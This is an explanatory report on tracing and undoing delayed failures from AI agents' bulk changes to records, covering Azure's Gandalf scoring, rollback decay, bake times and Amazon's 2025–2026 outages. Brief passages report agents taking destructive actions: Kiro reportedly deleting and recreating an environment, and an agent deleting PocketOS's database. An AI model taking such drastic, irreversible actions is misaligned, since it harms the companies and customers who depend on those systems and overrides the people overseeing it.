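A company that overlooks slow faults may still bake for long enough. Suppose half of all faults take 10 hours to appear on average and the other half take 1,000. With the original costs, the best wait is about 24 hours, while a company that knows only about the fast half would wait 30. Its more serious mistake would be to trust a clean result. After 30 hours without a failure, it would put the chance of a hidden fault at 0.1%, when it is really about 1%. It might then delete the saved billing values, which are its best protection against the slow half.

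## Tracing a late failure to its change and undoing it

When a failure appears weeks after the change that caused it, someone has to identify that change before undoing it. This gets harder every day because people and programs keep making other changes. Microsoft's Azure was receiving more than 300 rollouts a day when *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) described how the company traces failures to them. At that rate, an engineer has about 13 rollouts to consider if a failure took an hour to appear, and more than 9,000 if it took 30 days.

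Many of those rollouts touched other systems, so the engineer can rule them out. But about 45% of Azure's clusters (groups of servers) received more than one rollout in a day. Error logs often don't identify the change responsible either. *Inquest* (2026), which presents an agent for finding faulty code, points out that logs show where a system detected a failure, not where the cause lies.

Investigators usually start with the latest changes. The instructions for an AI incident investigator in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) give the highest priority to changes made within minutes before an alert, and lower priority to changes made well before it. This order is sensible for most outages, but if an agent's edit on 2 March caused a failure on the morning of 1 April, the edit would be near the bottom of the list.

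The search can take hours even at a company that keeps good records of its rollouts. In the Azure outage of 29 September 2026, the deployment that cleared a service's caches began at 09:38 UTC. By 11:21, engineers were checking recent deployments to the Azure OpenAI Service, where customers were getting errors, but the cause was in a different service. They linked the errors to the cache-clearing deployment at 16:30, half an hour after customers had recovered. In the gateway outage the next day, engineers took 75 minutes to pause the updates that had triggered it, and the pause didn't fully solve the problem. Microsoft needed another two hours to identify the other cause, an earlier change that had slowed a system the gateways depend on.

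A change can also do damage by removing a protection. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, cites a 2024 study of 256 incidents in which about 38% of the faulty software changes had made a system less able to cope with later faults. When such a fault occurs, investigators can easily mistake it for the whole cause. The study's method for finding these changes in advance is to cause faults deliberately in a test environment.

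### How Gandalf picks a suspect

Gandalf monitors errors across Azure and decides whether a rollout should stop. It first groups similar error messages into fault types, and uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. If the count departs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations, Gandalf looks for a change to blame:

1. Each fault votes for the changes made on the same machine before it, and vetoes those made there in the 72 hours after it.
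2. Gandalf counts each change's votes in four windows: the first hour after the change, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours, and the whole period since. These have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1.
3. It works out what share of the machines with the fault had received the change. If the share is below 80%, it drops that suspect.
4. It blames the remaining change with the highest score.
5. It reduces the score as the change gets older.

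A classifier trained on past cases then decides whether the fault has reached enough machines and customers to justify stopping the rollout.

The vetoes deal with faults that were already occurring before a change, which that change probably didn't cause. In a window with weight w, a change with P votes and V vetoes earns:

w × ln((P − V + 1)/(V + 1))

A change scores zero if it has at least as many vetoes as votes. The windows overlap, so a fault 30 minutes after a change counts in all four, with a total weight of 15, while a fault a week later counts only in the last window, with a weight of 1. The engineers set the weights from experience because they had no collection of failures with known causes to calculate them from.

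Suppose a company updates the network software on 20 servers at noon on Monday, and the disk software on the same servers at noon on Wednesday. Three servers crash on Wednesday morning, and six more crash between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning.

| | Network update (Monday) | Disk update (Wednesday) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, first hour | 0 | 0 |
| Votes, first 24 hours | 0 | 6 |
| Votes, first 72 hours | 9 | 6 |
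| Votes, whole period | 9 | 6 |
| Vetoes | 0 | 3 |
| Score before fading | 3 × ln 10 = 6.9 | 7 × ln 1 = 0 |

Gandalf would attribute the crashes to the network update. The disk update scores zero because three of the crashes came before it. It also fails the location test, since only six of the nine servers (67%) had received it when they crashed.

The result depends heavily on those early crashes. If one server had crashed on Wednesday morning and eight had crashed later, the disk update would score 7 × ln 4, or 9.7, while the network update would still score 6.9. The disk update would also pass the location test with 89%. Gandalf would then blame the disk update, even if the network update had caused all nine crashes.

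### What Gandalf caught and what misled it

Gandalf's fast path uses data from the hour before and the hour after each change and decides in about five minutes. Its slow path analyzes 30 days of data with more complex methods and takes about three hours. Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic problems in Azure appear within an hour of a rollout.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in rollouts of the software that runs customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. The paper also reports 100% recall, meaning bad rollouts caused no high-impact outages in that period. But a late failure that nobody connected with a rollout wouldn't have lowered that figure.

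In one of the failures, operating systems began to crash between 24 and 72 hours after an update to the network agent (an ordinary program on each server, not an AI agent). The upgrade script had missed one version of the hardware, which left old firmware running with a new driver. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update, even though many others were under way in the same clusters. A 12-hour bake, the length Amazon typically uses for its first wave, would have ended before the first crash.

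Gandalf sometimes traced errors correctly when engineers did not. One team dismissed a Gandalf warning because, in the team's experience, errors of that kind were unrelated to its service. The release manager let the rollout continue, Gandalf raised the same alarm at the next stage, and the team then found that its own change had caused the errors.

Gandalf can also blame the wrong change. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer later updated the operating system on a virtual machine. That second update failed when it tried to use the folder, so Gandalf blamed it. No faults had come before the operating system update, so Gandalf's scoring gave it no vetoes. A list of what each update had deleted would have helped an engineer far more than the timing did.

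The scoring gets worse as delays get longer. If an agent's edit on 2 March causes wrong invoices on 1 April, the edit falls only in the window with a weight of 1. An unrelated change made to the same accounts half an hour before the invoices went out would score 15 times as much. The gap widens further because scores fade with age. If the formula measures age in days, as its 90-day limit suggests, a change loses about four fifths of its score between its first and fifth days.

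Gandalf uses fading because the same error message often returns with a new cause after engineers have fixed the old one. Without fading, its precision fell by 58.8%. But fading makes it harder to trace any fault that doesn't appear until a particular date.

The location test doesn't help with this kind of error either. The agent edited all 20,000 accounts, so every wrong invoice belongs to an account it edited, but the same is true of any other change that reached every account. Gandalf's scoring is suited to stopping rollouts that are still under way, but tracing April's invoices to a March edit requires another method.

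### What has followed Gandalf

Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a successor to Gandalf. In a later account, Microsoft reports that many Azure services use Gandalf as the default check on every release. In a post on Microsoft's community site, Patel (2025) proposes a system that models how services depend on each other and automatically reverses changes that slow them down.

Meta's Service Health Checker is probably the closest recent counterpart at another company. Every code and configuration change at Meta has to pass it. It compares changed machines with unchanged ones, as Google's canaries do. It also uses past correlations between services to identify others that a change might harm, and runs their checks too. But the checks KL and colleagues describe run at each stage of a rollout, so they would miss a fault that appears weeks after the last stage.

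Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that companies have made progress in detecting bad changes automatically, but engineers still do most of the work of finding a failure's specific cause. Their system uses a language model to detect bad changes and find the causes of failures. It looks up similar past cases and writes out its reasoning so that an engineer can check how it reached its answer. The system did better than existing methods on data from three industrial sources.

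### Testing the suspects

A ranking only produces suspects, but these can often be tested. *CARE* (2026), a paper on failures of customer-service agents, recommends replaying a failure while varying one possible cause at a time. In the billing example, the company could copy an affected account and preview its invoice four times: with neither of two suspected changes, with each alone, and with both. If only the last preview is wrong, neither change was enough to cause the error by itself.

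Separating causes matters most when changes overlap, as Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code did. *AUDITA* (2026) tested methods of assigning blame for errors planted in teams of agents solving maths problems. In almost every incident, another agent had a duty to catch the error, so naming only the agent that made it left out a second cause. An incident review should therefore allow for more than one cause. *CARE* also allows "unknown" as an answer, which is better than a confident guess that leads someone to undo a harmless change.

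Language models have had mixed results at tracing failures to their source. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one method that named the responsible agent correctly 53.5% of the time and a 2025 method that found the decisive step 36.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better. The work advises keeping people in charge of assigning causes, and warns that a log sorted by finishing time can make the last agent to finish look responsible for a conflict it didn't cause.

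### The record an agent should leave

Whoever investigates the invoices on 1 April can't ask the agent why it changed a price, because its session ended on 2 March and its context (the text the model was working from) may be gone. A new session of the same model could produce a plausible reason, but without a record that reason would be a guess.

Much of the research on undoing agents' actions assumes that the session is still running. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for returning to an earlier state when its approach isn't working. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together. The STRATUS system keeps a stack of the actions taken so that a separate undo agent can reverse them, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. These tools are useful if somebody notices the mistake within minutes.

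*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between restoring an agent's context and restoring the outside world, a difference that matters more after a month. A program can always return the context to an earlier point by cutting off the later text, but the outside world can be only partly restored, depending on what the agent did to it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with any form of rollback, and fewer that could reverse an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. It adds that an agent must record how to reverse each action when it takes it, because it is too late to do so during the rollback. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires a list of every action that had an outside effect, with a compensating action for each where one exists.

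For a delayed failure, the record also needs dates and an owner. In the example of the 20,000 accounts, it could look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Items touched | The number of every account, with the time of each edit |
| Values | Each field before and after the edit |
| Rule | "Remove credentials with no use since 31 January", with the exceptions the agent made |
| Reason | The request, who made it and who approved it |
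| Owner | The billing team, with a named person and a deputy |
| Dated triggers | 31 March (report), 1 April (invoices), 1 May (grace period ends), January (export) |
| Undated triggers | The first refund and the first payment by bank transfer |
| Scheduled checks | What to compare on each date, what counts as a pass, and who hears about a failure |
| Undo | The steps, the conditions under which they are safe, and the date on which the saved values expire |

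The dated triggers make the search on 1 April much shorter, because the investigator can look for records that list that date as a trigger instead of checking thousands of changes. If nobody anticipated the trigger, the investigator can search for the affected account's number and see every bulk change that touched it.

The record of a change should include the account numbers as well as the query that selected them. A query for "accounts with an empty tax field" would return a different set on 1 April because the agent has since filled in the field.

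The program that makes the edits should write the record as it goes, since the model may see only a line of output at the end. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes that a system confirm it has saved the old state before each action that needs a saved copy to be undone. If the save fails, the system treats the action as harder to undo. In the paper's file tests, this stopped the edit.

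Old values can be sensitive. An attacker who obtained the record could use any working passwords in it, so for credentials it is better to disable the original and save only its identifier. The record also should not keep copies of personal data that the company is legally required to erase. The agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, because an agent that can damage the accounts might also damage the record.

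### Who should run the later checks

An ordinary scheduler can run most of the checks, since a task like comparing the April invoices with those from March doesn't require judgement. If some invoices differ, a person on the owning team should decide what to do, perhaps with help from an agent that didn't make the change.

An agent that checks its own work is likely to repeat its assumptions. If it decided that a credential was unused because a 30-day log showed no activity, it will probably look at the same kind of log again and conclude that nothing is wrong. A new session of the same model has no memory of the first decision but may reason the same way.

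Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, measured how often agents foresee faults in their own changes. They collected 212 cases from open-source software in which one change introduced a fault and a later change fixed it, a median of 88 days afterwards. They had eleven models attempt the first change. On average, the models completed the stated task 61% of the time, but completed it and avoided the fault only 15% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5, did both 25% of the time.

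The models usually had the skill to fix the fault. When the researchers described it to five of them, they fixed it 91% of the time on average. In one case, all eleven models missed a problem that took a single line to fix.

Asking the agents to review their finished work helped somewhat. Opus 5 improved from 25% to 36%, but the share of stated tasks it completed fell from 78% to 68%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about 6 points, but its share of stated tasks completed fell by nearly 15 points. The researchers suggest that a broader review can uncover hidden faults but also break things that worked.

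These tests involved code rather than customer records, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest writing down exactly what each check should compare. An instruction to "make sure the billing change is fine" leaves the agent to work out what might have gone wrong, which was the hard part in the tests. An agent that finds a problem during a check should also report it rather than repair it. The company can prevent repairs by giving the agent read-only access.

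People also lose interest in maintaining health checks. KL and colleagues found that the owners of Meta's checks moved on to other work, while the services changed and the checks no longer measured what they were supposed to. Most owners never changed the default check, so improving the defaults did more good than helping owners write better checks.

A company could apply this to agents by giving every bulk change a default set of checks, such as one each after the next invoice run, quarter-end and year-end. If a check doesn't run, the owner should get an alert, just as they would if it failed. Otherwise, a broken scheduler would look the same as a year of passed checks.

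### Why rollback decays

On the afternoon of 2 March, the company can undo the agent's edit by restoring the old values. By April, other people have worked on the same accounts, and restoring all the old values would undo their work too.

Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with small files. A program edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the first edit:

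- Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later work every time.
- Restoring it only if nobody had touched the file since the edit preserved the later work but left the mistake in place.
- Comparing the saved copy, the edited file and the current file removed the mistake and kept the later work. If both edits had changed the same line, this method stopped and left the decision to a person.

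In a more worrying test, the researchers created a database table, another writer added a row to it, and rolling back the change by deleting the table erased that row too. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, so the rollback would have passed a check that only compared the database with its original state.

Undoing "the last change" is risky for the same reason. In a version-control test, an agent saved a change and a colleague saved another on top of it. The standard command for going back one change removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. A stack of actions like the one in STRATUS has the same weakness after a month, because it doesn't include other people's actions.

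The more of each record a company tries to restore, the sooner a rollback will overwrite later edits. Suppose people edit 1% of customer records each day for ordinary reasons, but only 0.1% of billing fields. If the edits fall on accounts at random, the share still untouched t days after the agent's change is 0.99^t for whole records and 0.999^t for billing fields.

| Time since the agent's edit | Whole records untouched | Billing fields untouched |
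|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 74% | 97% |
| 90 days | 40% | 91% |
| 1 year | 3% | 69% |

In practice, the shares would fall more slowly, because people tend to edit the same busy accounts repeatedly. But the difference between the columns is still a strong reason to save and restore individual fields instead of whole records. Restoring a full database backup would be even worse, because it would also remove every order and payment made since 2 March.

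The company can protect later edits by restoring each old price only if the current price is still the one the agent set. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, conditional reversals like this worked when someone had since edited a different row, and did nothing when someone had edited the same row.

If a staff member confirmed the agent's price with the customer and re-entered it, the condition would still hold, and the rollback would replace a price the customer had agreed to. Comparing the time of the last edit as well would catch this. The check and the restoration should also happen in a single database operation, so that nobody can change the price between them. The researchers' tests made changes one after another, so they didn't cover this case.

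### When a correction has to replace the rollback

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The old state must still exist in full, the person or program restoring it must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Their system sorts an agent's actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse.

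An action's class can change before a delayed failure appears. On 2 March, a wrong price meets all three conditions. On 1 April the invoice goes out, a customer sees it, and the third condition fails. The company can still restore the price, but that doesn't recall the invoice or refund the money. It has to compensate, which means making up for the old action with a new one, such as issuing a credit. The first condition can also fail if the saved values expire or the recovery window for deleted data closes.

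Databases have used compensation since at least 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long job made of steps that each have a compensating action. According to *POLAR*, a system called SagaLLM applies this idea to agents by preparing the compensating actions during planning and running them in reverse order if something fails. After a month, a prepared action may no longer be enough. "Restore the old price" was a complete remedy on 2 March but only a partial one by 2 April, so the record should give the date when each prepared action stops being sufficient.

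Suppose the company discovers on 1 April, after the invoice run, that the agent entered a wrong price for 1,000 customers. At the rates in the table, staff have since changed about 30 of those prices, and the other 970 or so are still as the agent left them. Restoring whole records would overwrite later edits for about 260 customers.

| What the company finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The price is as the agent left it, and no invoice has gone out | Restore the old price |
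| The price is as the agent left it, and an invoice has gone out | Restore the old price and correct the invoice |
| Someone has changed the price since | Leave it, and ask a person to review the price and the invoice |
| The saved price is missing | Work it out from the February invoice or the contract |
| The old price would now be wrong, for example because the customer has changed plans | Enter the price that should apply today |

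On 1 April, none of the accounts is in the first row. If somebody had compared the prices a day earlier, about 970 accounts would have been in that row, and a program could have repaired them in minutes without any customer knowing.

It is easy to overestimate what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue covers 536 tools that agents can use. When one of them reviewed 148 of its ratings with AI assistance, 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo and only six to an easier one. The review wasn't independent.

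Undoing a bulk change is itself a bulk change and can go wrong in the same ways. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the Azure Front Door outage described earlier, engineers manually cleaned up faulty customer data that a defect had created two days before. The clean-up bypassed the Microsoft protection system that had been stopping the data from spreading, according to Tiwari and colleagues, so the data reached the next stage and crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

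In the gateway outage of September 2026, engineers tried their rollback in one region and checked the results before extending it to the rest. The whole process took an hour. The company in the example could likewise restore 20 prices first, preview those customers' May invoices, and then restore the other 950.

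## What waiting costs when agents work fast

Late failures take a lot of work to trace and repair, which is a reason to bake changes for longer. But companies often use agents to get a job done quickly. If a clerk spent two minutes on each of 20,000 accounts, the work would take about 83 eight-hour days, while an agent's program might finish in two minutes. A five-day bake stretches the agent's job to five days, nearly all of it waiting, but the company still gets the result months before the clerk would have finished.

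### Delay and throughput

A bake delays the benefits of a change, but it doesn't have to reduce how many changes an agent completes per day, because the agent can start other changes while the first one bakes. If it starts four changes a day and each bakes for five days, none finishes in the first five days, but four finish every day after that, the same rate as without a bake.

The harm from waiting depends on what the change was meant to fix. Suppose the old billing data overcharges 1,000 customers by $10 a month, and ten of them are in the canary. Waiting from 2 March to 7 March costs the customers nothing, because no invoices go out in that time. But if the company waits to see the canary's real invoices on 1 April, the other 990 customers get another wrong invoice that same morning.

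Waiting reduces throughput when changes depend on one another. A migration with ten steps that must run in order, each followed by a five-day bake, takes at least 50 days. A person who needs three days of work for each step would take 80 days, so even an agent that did the work instantly would save only 30.

### How many changes are in flight

Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, applies a rule that the operations researcher John Little published in 1961. In a stable system, the average time a job takes equals the average number of jobs in progress divided by the rate at which they finish. For bakes, the same rule gives:

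changes in flight = changes per day × bake time in days

With a five-day bake, four changes a day leave 20 in flight, and 80 a day leave 400.

| | 4 changes a day | 80 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in flight | 20 | 400 |
| Pairs of changes in flight | 190 | 79,800 |
| Accounts that are in no canary | 82% | 2% |
| Changes made in the three days after a given change | 12 | 240 |
| Chance that at least one of those depends on the given change | 11% | 91% |

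The third row assumes that each change has its own random canary of 200 accounts out of 20,000. The last row assumes that each later change has a 1% chance of depending on the earlier one.

Pairs matter because two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. If one pair in 10,000 is harmful, the expected number of harmful pairs rises from 0.02 to about eight. Separate canaries are also poor at finding these pairs, because two random canaries of 200 accounts share only two accounts on average, so few accounts receive both changes until the company has promoted both. Using the same 200 accounts for every canary would combine the changes earlier, but those customers would suffer every fault, and a complaint from one of them could have 400 possible causes.

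Rollback gets harder for a similar reason. If a fault appears three days after a change, and changes are being made at the slower rate, undoing that change will probably disturb nothing else. At the faster rate, undoing it will almost certainly break something an agent has since built on it.

Some damage may come from many changes combined. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify had to review its quality controls after the increase. Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that individual releases can look healthy while small regressions accumulate. If each of 400 changes makes a page 0.05% slower, the page ends up about 22% slower, though no canary would detect a 0.05% slowdown.

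Bakes can run side by side, so each change still takes five days however many others are baking. But a team can't add people to answer alarms as easily as it can add bakes. At the 2.7% false-positive rate that Meta reached for its deployment checks, four good changes a day produce a false alarm about every nine days, while 80 a day produce about two every day. Once people can't keep up, more work in progress means longer waits. In an example from Confident Commit, a team can finish only ten changes a week, so the average change takes two weeks with 20 in progress and four weeks with 40.

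Many software teams seem to have reached that point. Confident Commit, a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, covers more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. Daily activity on unfinished branches of code had grown by 40% since the first quarter, but activity on the main branch, where finished work goes, had grown by only 17%. The newsletter suggests that teams may be using AI to start more work rather than to finish it faster. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes a similar pattern in the company's own data. Developers with AI assistants merged 98% more code changes, while their organisations' delivery figures stayed flat. Both companies sell products to teams with this problem, so they have an interest in finding it.

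### The case for moving quickly

Brooker points out that teams that release frequently tend to ship smaller changes, which they understand better. If a change touches one field, an engineer can usually guess what it might have broken. Long waits encourage people to save up changes and release them together, which makes the next failure harder to explain.

Waiting also leaves known problems in place. When researchers publish a security flaw, attackers may learn of it at the same time as the companies that need to fix it. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw on any given day, and the patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally harmful failure. Waiting five days would add a nearly 5% chance of an attack in order to avoid at most a 0.5% chance of a failure. The company should patch at once, perhaps after running a canary for a few minutes to make sure that the patched servers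 start.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that disables credentials after a leak. Speed is most justified when the current state is dangerous. Operators can easily overlook this because baking a change normally rests on the assumption that the old version is the safe one.

### The case for waiting

Working slowly limits the damage from a delayed fault. The clerk changes 240 accounts a day, so if a fault takes three days to appear, 720 accounts have it by then, whereas the agent has already changed all 20,000. When people did this work by hand, their pace made every change a staged rollout, and a bake restores some of that protection.

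Brooker makes the point more generally in an argument about redundancy. A server that is down for one month a year is available about 92% of the time. Two such servers, either of which can do the work, provide 99.3% availability if they fail independently, but only 92% if they fail together. Changes to a live system are one of the main reasons that redundant servers fail together. An agent that applies the same faulty rule to both servers within a minute removes the benefit of having two. Waiting between the two changes keeps one server working until the fault has had time to appear.

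Some damage also remains after a rollback, such as deleted records. Brooker adds that queued requests and half-finished work can need repair too. If the agent's wrong prices have already gone into a queue of renewal offers, restoring the old prices won't change those offers.

### What surveys show about AI and stability

DORA, a research programme at Google, studies how software teams work. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

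In the full report, Google (2025) measures AI adoption by asking how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem. It estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who had adopted AI more would report faster software delivery but also more instability, meaning that more of what the team released went wrong. The report plots these effects in standard deviations on a scale that ends at 0.2, so none of them is large.

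Heavier users of AI reported slower delivery in 2024 but faster delivery in 2025, and more instability in both years. They also reported better code in 2025, which suggests that the instability comes from problems testing and releasing a larger volume of changes rather than from worse code. Google offers this as a hypothesis, and the survey can't confirm it.

The researchers found no evidence that instability did less harm among people who used AI more. They were testing the argument that more failures matter less because teams that release quickly can also repair quickly. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

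The report also calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". It sorts teams into seven groups, and the two best, which make up nearly 40% of respondents, combined fast delivery with low instability. Brooker says there is a trade-off. Both can be right, because DORA compares different teams, while Brooker discusses how quickly to roll out a given change. A team with excellent tests may be faster and more stable than another team, and would still catch more faults if it waited another day.

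These results are only moderately informative about agents and late failures. People rated their own work, and the report cites a study in which developers believed AI had made them 20% more efficient when it had slowed them by 19%. A single survey can't show that AI caused the instability. This one also predates the agents of 2026 and doesn't separate failures that appeared immediately from those that took a month.

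A later report, Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), warns that testing and change approval must grow with the volume of code. Its sample calculator assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which InfoQ (2026) notes costs the imaginary company $344,000 in downtime. The rise is assumed, not measured, but it is useful for comparing the effects of failure rate and volume. If a company also increased its changes from four a day to 80, its failures would rise from one every five days to nearly five a day. That is 24 times as many, and the extra volume alone would make it 20 times.

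### Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026

Amazon has the best-known record of outages linked to AI tools, though it disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending failed in one region for 13 hours, mainly affecting China. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* cites a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

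Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured an access role and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual action. The failure affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. According to the statement in Engadget, Kiro asks for permission by default before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

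The two accounts are largely compatible. If the *Financial Times* is right about the deletion, the agent chose a drastic action and its permissions allowed it, so both contributed. A longer bake after the deletion would not have helped, because the service was already gone.

Amazon's retail site had more serious trouble in March 2026, with four high-severity incidents in a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites press reports that an outage on 2 March showed customers wrong delivery times and led to about 120,000 lost orders, and that another on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it.

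The extent of AI's responsibility is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. According to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions, the reference was deleted before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents reviewed involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. None of the incidents involved AI-written code.

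The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such rule for engineers who use AI. In *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant whose post drew wide attention to the outages, said the lesson was to avoid "speed for its own sake", not to avoid using AI.

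These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents break things. They are better evidence of how much speed a company will give up for stability, since Amazon accepted slower changes to its most important retail systems for three months. Amazon also chose to add reviews rather than a bake. A reviewer might spot a billing error that a five-day bake would miss because it stays hidden until the next invoice. But reviews take up people's time, and if a team can review 20 changes a day while its agents produce 80, the queue grows by 60 every day.

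### Why the known agent failures are fast ones

When an agent deletes an environment, the service stops and the deletion is near the top of the log. The same happened at PocketOS, where an agent deleted the database with one request. An edit that fails a month later is much harder to trace to the agent, so public records will overrepresent agents' fast failures relative to slow ones.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent's bulk change failing weeks later. The closest is probably one that Singer mentions briefly. In 2026, an automated upgrade of a dependency (outside code that a program relies on) passed Spotify's checks, then failed in the live service and affected users. Singer doesn't say how long the delay was or whether an AI agent was involved, and Spotify was automating such changes long before it used agents for them.

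The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents seldom cause late failures. Companies have only recently begun using agents for large volumes of work, so many yearly exports and audits haven't taken place since. The volume is also growing. Spotify's agents recently helped move its backend services to a new version of Java in three days. The company now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns each service, and is adding capacity for rollbacks.

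### Setting the wait by what can be undone

A company can use more than one bake time. Dauginis and Chen explain in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that the canary system at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, watches a new release for a relatively long time before promoting it but rolls it back soon after a check fails. Delaying a good release for a while does less harm than leaving a bad one running.

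The company used to wait a fixed 60 minutes between each of its three regions, but many bad releases still reached the third. The automated system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. After several improvements to its checks, it caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases grew by only 28%. Some of that rise could come from engineers writing more bad releases, but better checks probably account for much of it. These results concern faults that show up within one deployment.

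Automatically rolling back edits to records is less obviously safe, because it can overwrite other people's work. An agent should stop at the first sign of trouble and let a person decide whether to undo its changes. Stopping does little harm, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

The length of the wait can also depend on how easily the company could reverse the change later:

1. Split the job into steps that the company can undo cheaply and steps that it can't.
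2. Promote the reversible steps after a short bake, and save the old values.
3. Hold back the irreversible steps until the events that could reveal a fault have passed.
4. Check the reversible steps again just before the date on which they stop being reversible.

Suppose that of 80 changes a day, 72 are reversible and bake for one day, while eight contain an irreversible step that the company holds for 30 days. By Little's law, an average of 72 × 1 + 8 × 30 = 312 changes are in flight, compared with 400 under a uniform five-day bake, even though the irreversible steps wait six times as long. If all 80 waited for 30 days, there would be 2,400.

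In the cost formula, delaying the irreversible step reduces the loss from a hidden fault, so the rest of the job needs less watching. The people who benefit from the change still get most of what they wanted right away. For example, the company can disable credentials now and delete them later.

Reversible changes can still do harm. If a customer's delivery system stops for an hour because an agent disabled its credential, turning the credential back on doesn't deliver that hour's parcels. The short bake before promotion is meant to catch faults like this one, which appear quickly and do immediate harm.

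### Grouping changes and limiting their number

Grouping is the simplest way to have fewer changes baking separately. If a company combines its 80 daily changes into four groups of 20, it has 20 groups baking instead of 400 separate changes. But if each change has a 2% chance of being faulty, about 33% of the groups would contain at least one fault and fail, even though most of the changes in them would be good.

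Finding the faulty change is slow if the fault is slow to appear. Testing half the group, then half of what remains, takes up to five rounds for 20 changes. If the fault takes five days to appear each time, the search could last 25 days. Testing all 20 separately at the same time would take only five days, but the company would be running 20 canaries again.

Grouping makes most sense for changes that share a rule, a trigger and a way to undo them. Two hundred corrections to the same billing field belong together, because they will succeed or fail on the same invoices. The agent's original job combined three unrelated changes. If the company treats them as one, the billing correction has to wait for the yearly export.

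A company can also cap the number of changes in flight, as factories that follow Toyota's methods limit the unfinished parts between stations. With a cap of 100 and a five-day bake, the company can start an average of 20 new changes a day, by Little's law. If an agent proposes 80 a day, the queue will grow by 60 a day. The company then has to decide which changes are worth making, or find a way to test them faster. It should keep a few places free for security fixes, because those are the most urgent.

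Some changes are more likely than others to interfere with one another, but a cap on the total treats them all the same. It may be better to block only a second change to the same field of the same account while the first is baking. Unrelated work can continue, and if the first change turns out to be wrong, no other agent will have edited the field in the meantime. This wouldn't catch changes that interfere indirectly, such as two that fill the same disk, so a loose overall cap is still useful.

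### A faster schedule for the 20,000 accounts

On 2 March, the company could split the agent's job into three parts and give each its own canary of 200 accounts, with no account in more than one canary. It could then trace a complaint from a canary account to one part of the job.

| Part of the job | Done for all accounts by | Step held back | Held until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 5 March (disabled) | Deleting them | After the yearly export in January |
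| Billing fields | 3 March (corrected) | Finalising any invoice that looks wrong | A person has reviewed it on 1 April |
| Retention | 4 March (old data hidden) | Erasing the data | 30 April, a month after the quarterly report |

The credentials take longest to promote because disabling the wrong one can stop a customer's program immediately. The company could disable them for the canary on 2 March, for 2,000 accounts on 3 March and for the rest over the next two days, always in working hours. If the quarterly report fails on 31 March, somebody can turn its credential back on in minutes.

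The company can release the billing correction to everyone after one day of watching the canary, because it can preview every invoice and restore any price until the invoices are sent. It should compare the prices once more on 31 March, the day before the invoice run. Most importantly, the 990 overcharged customers outside the canary get a correct invoice on 1 April.

Retention is the hardest of the three. Holding the data until the February audit would cover every date on the list, but for 11 months the company would be keeping data it had decided to erase. It can instead exempt from the new rule the kinds of records last year's auditors asked for.

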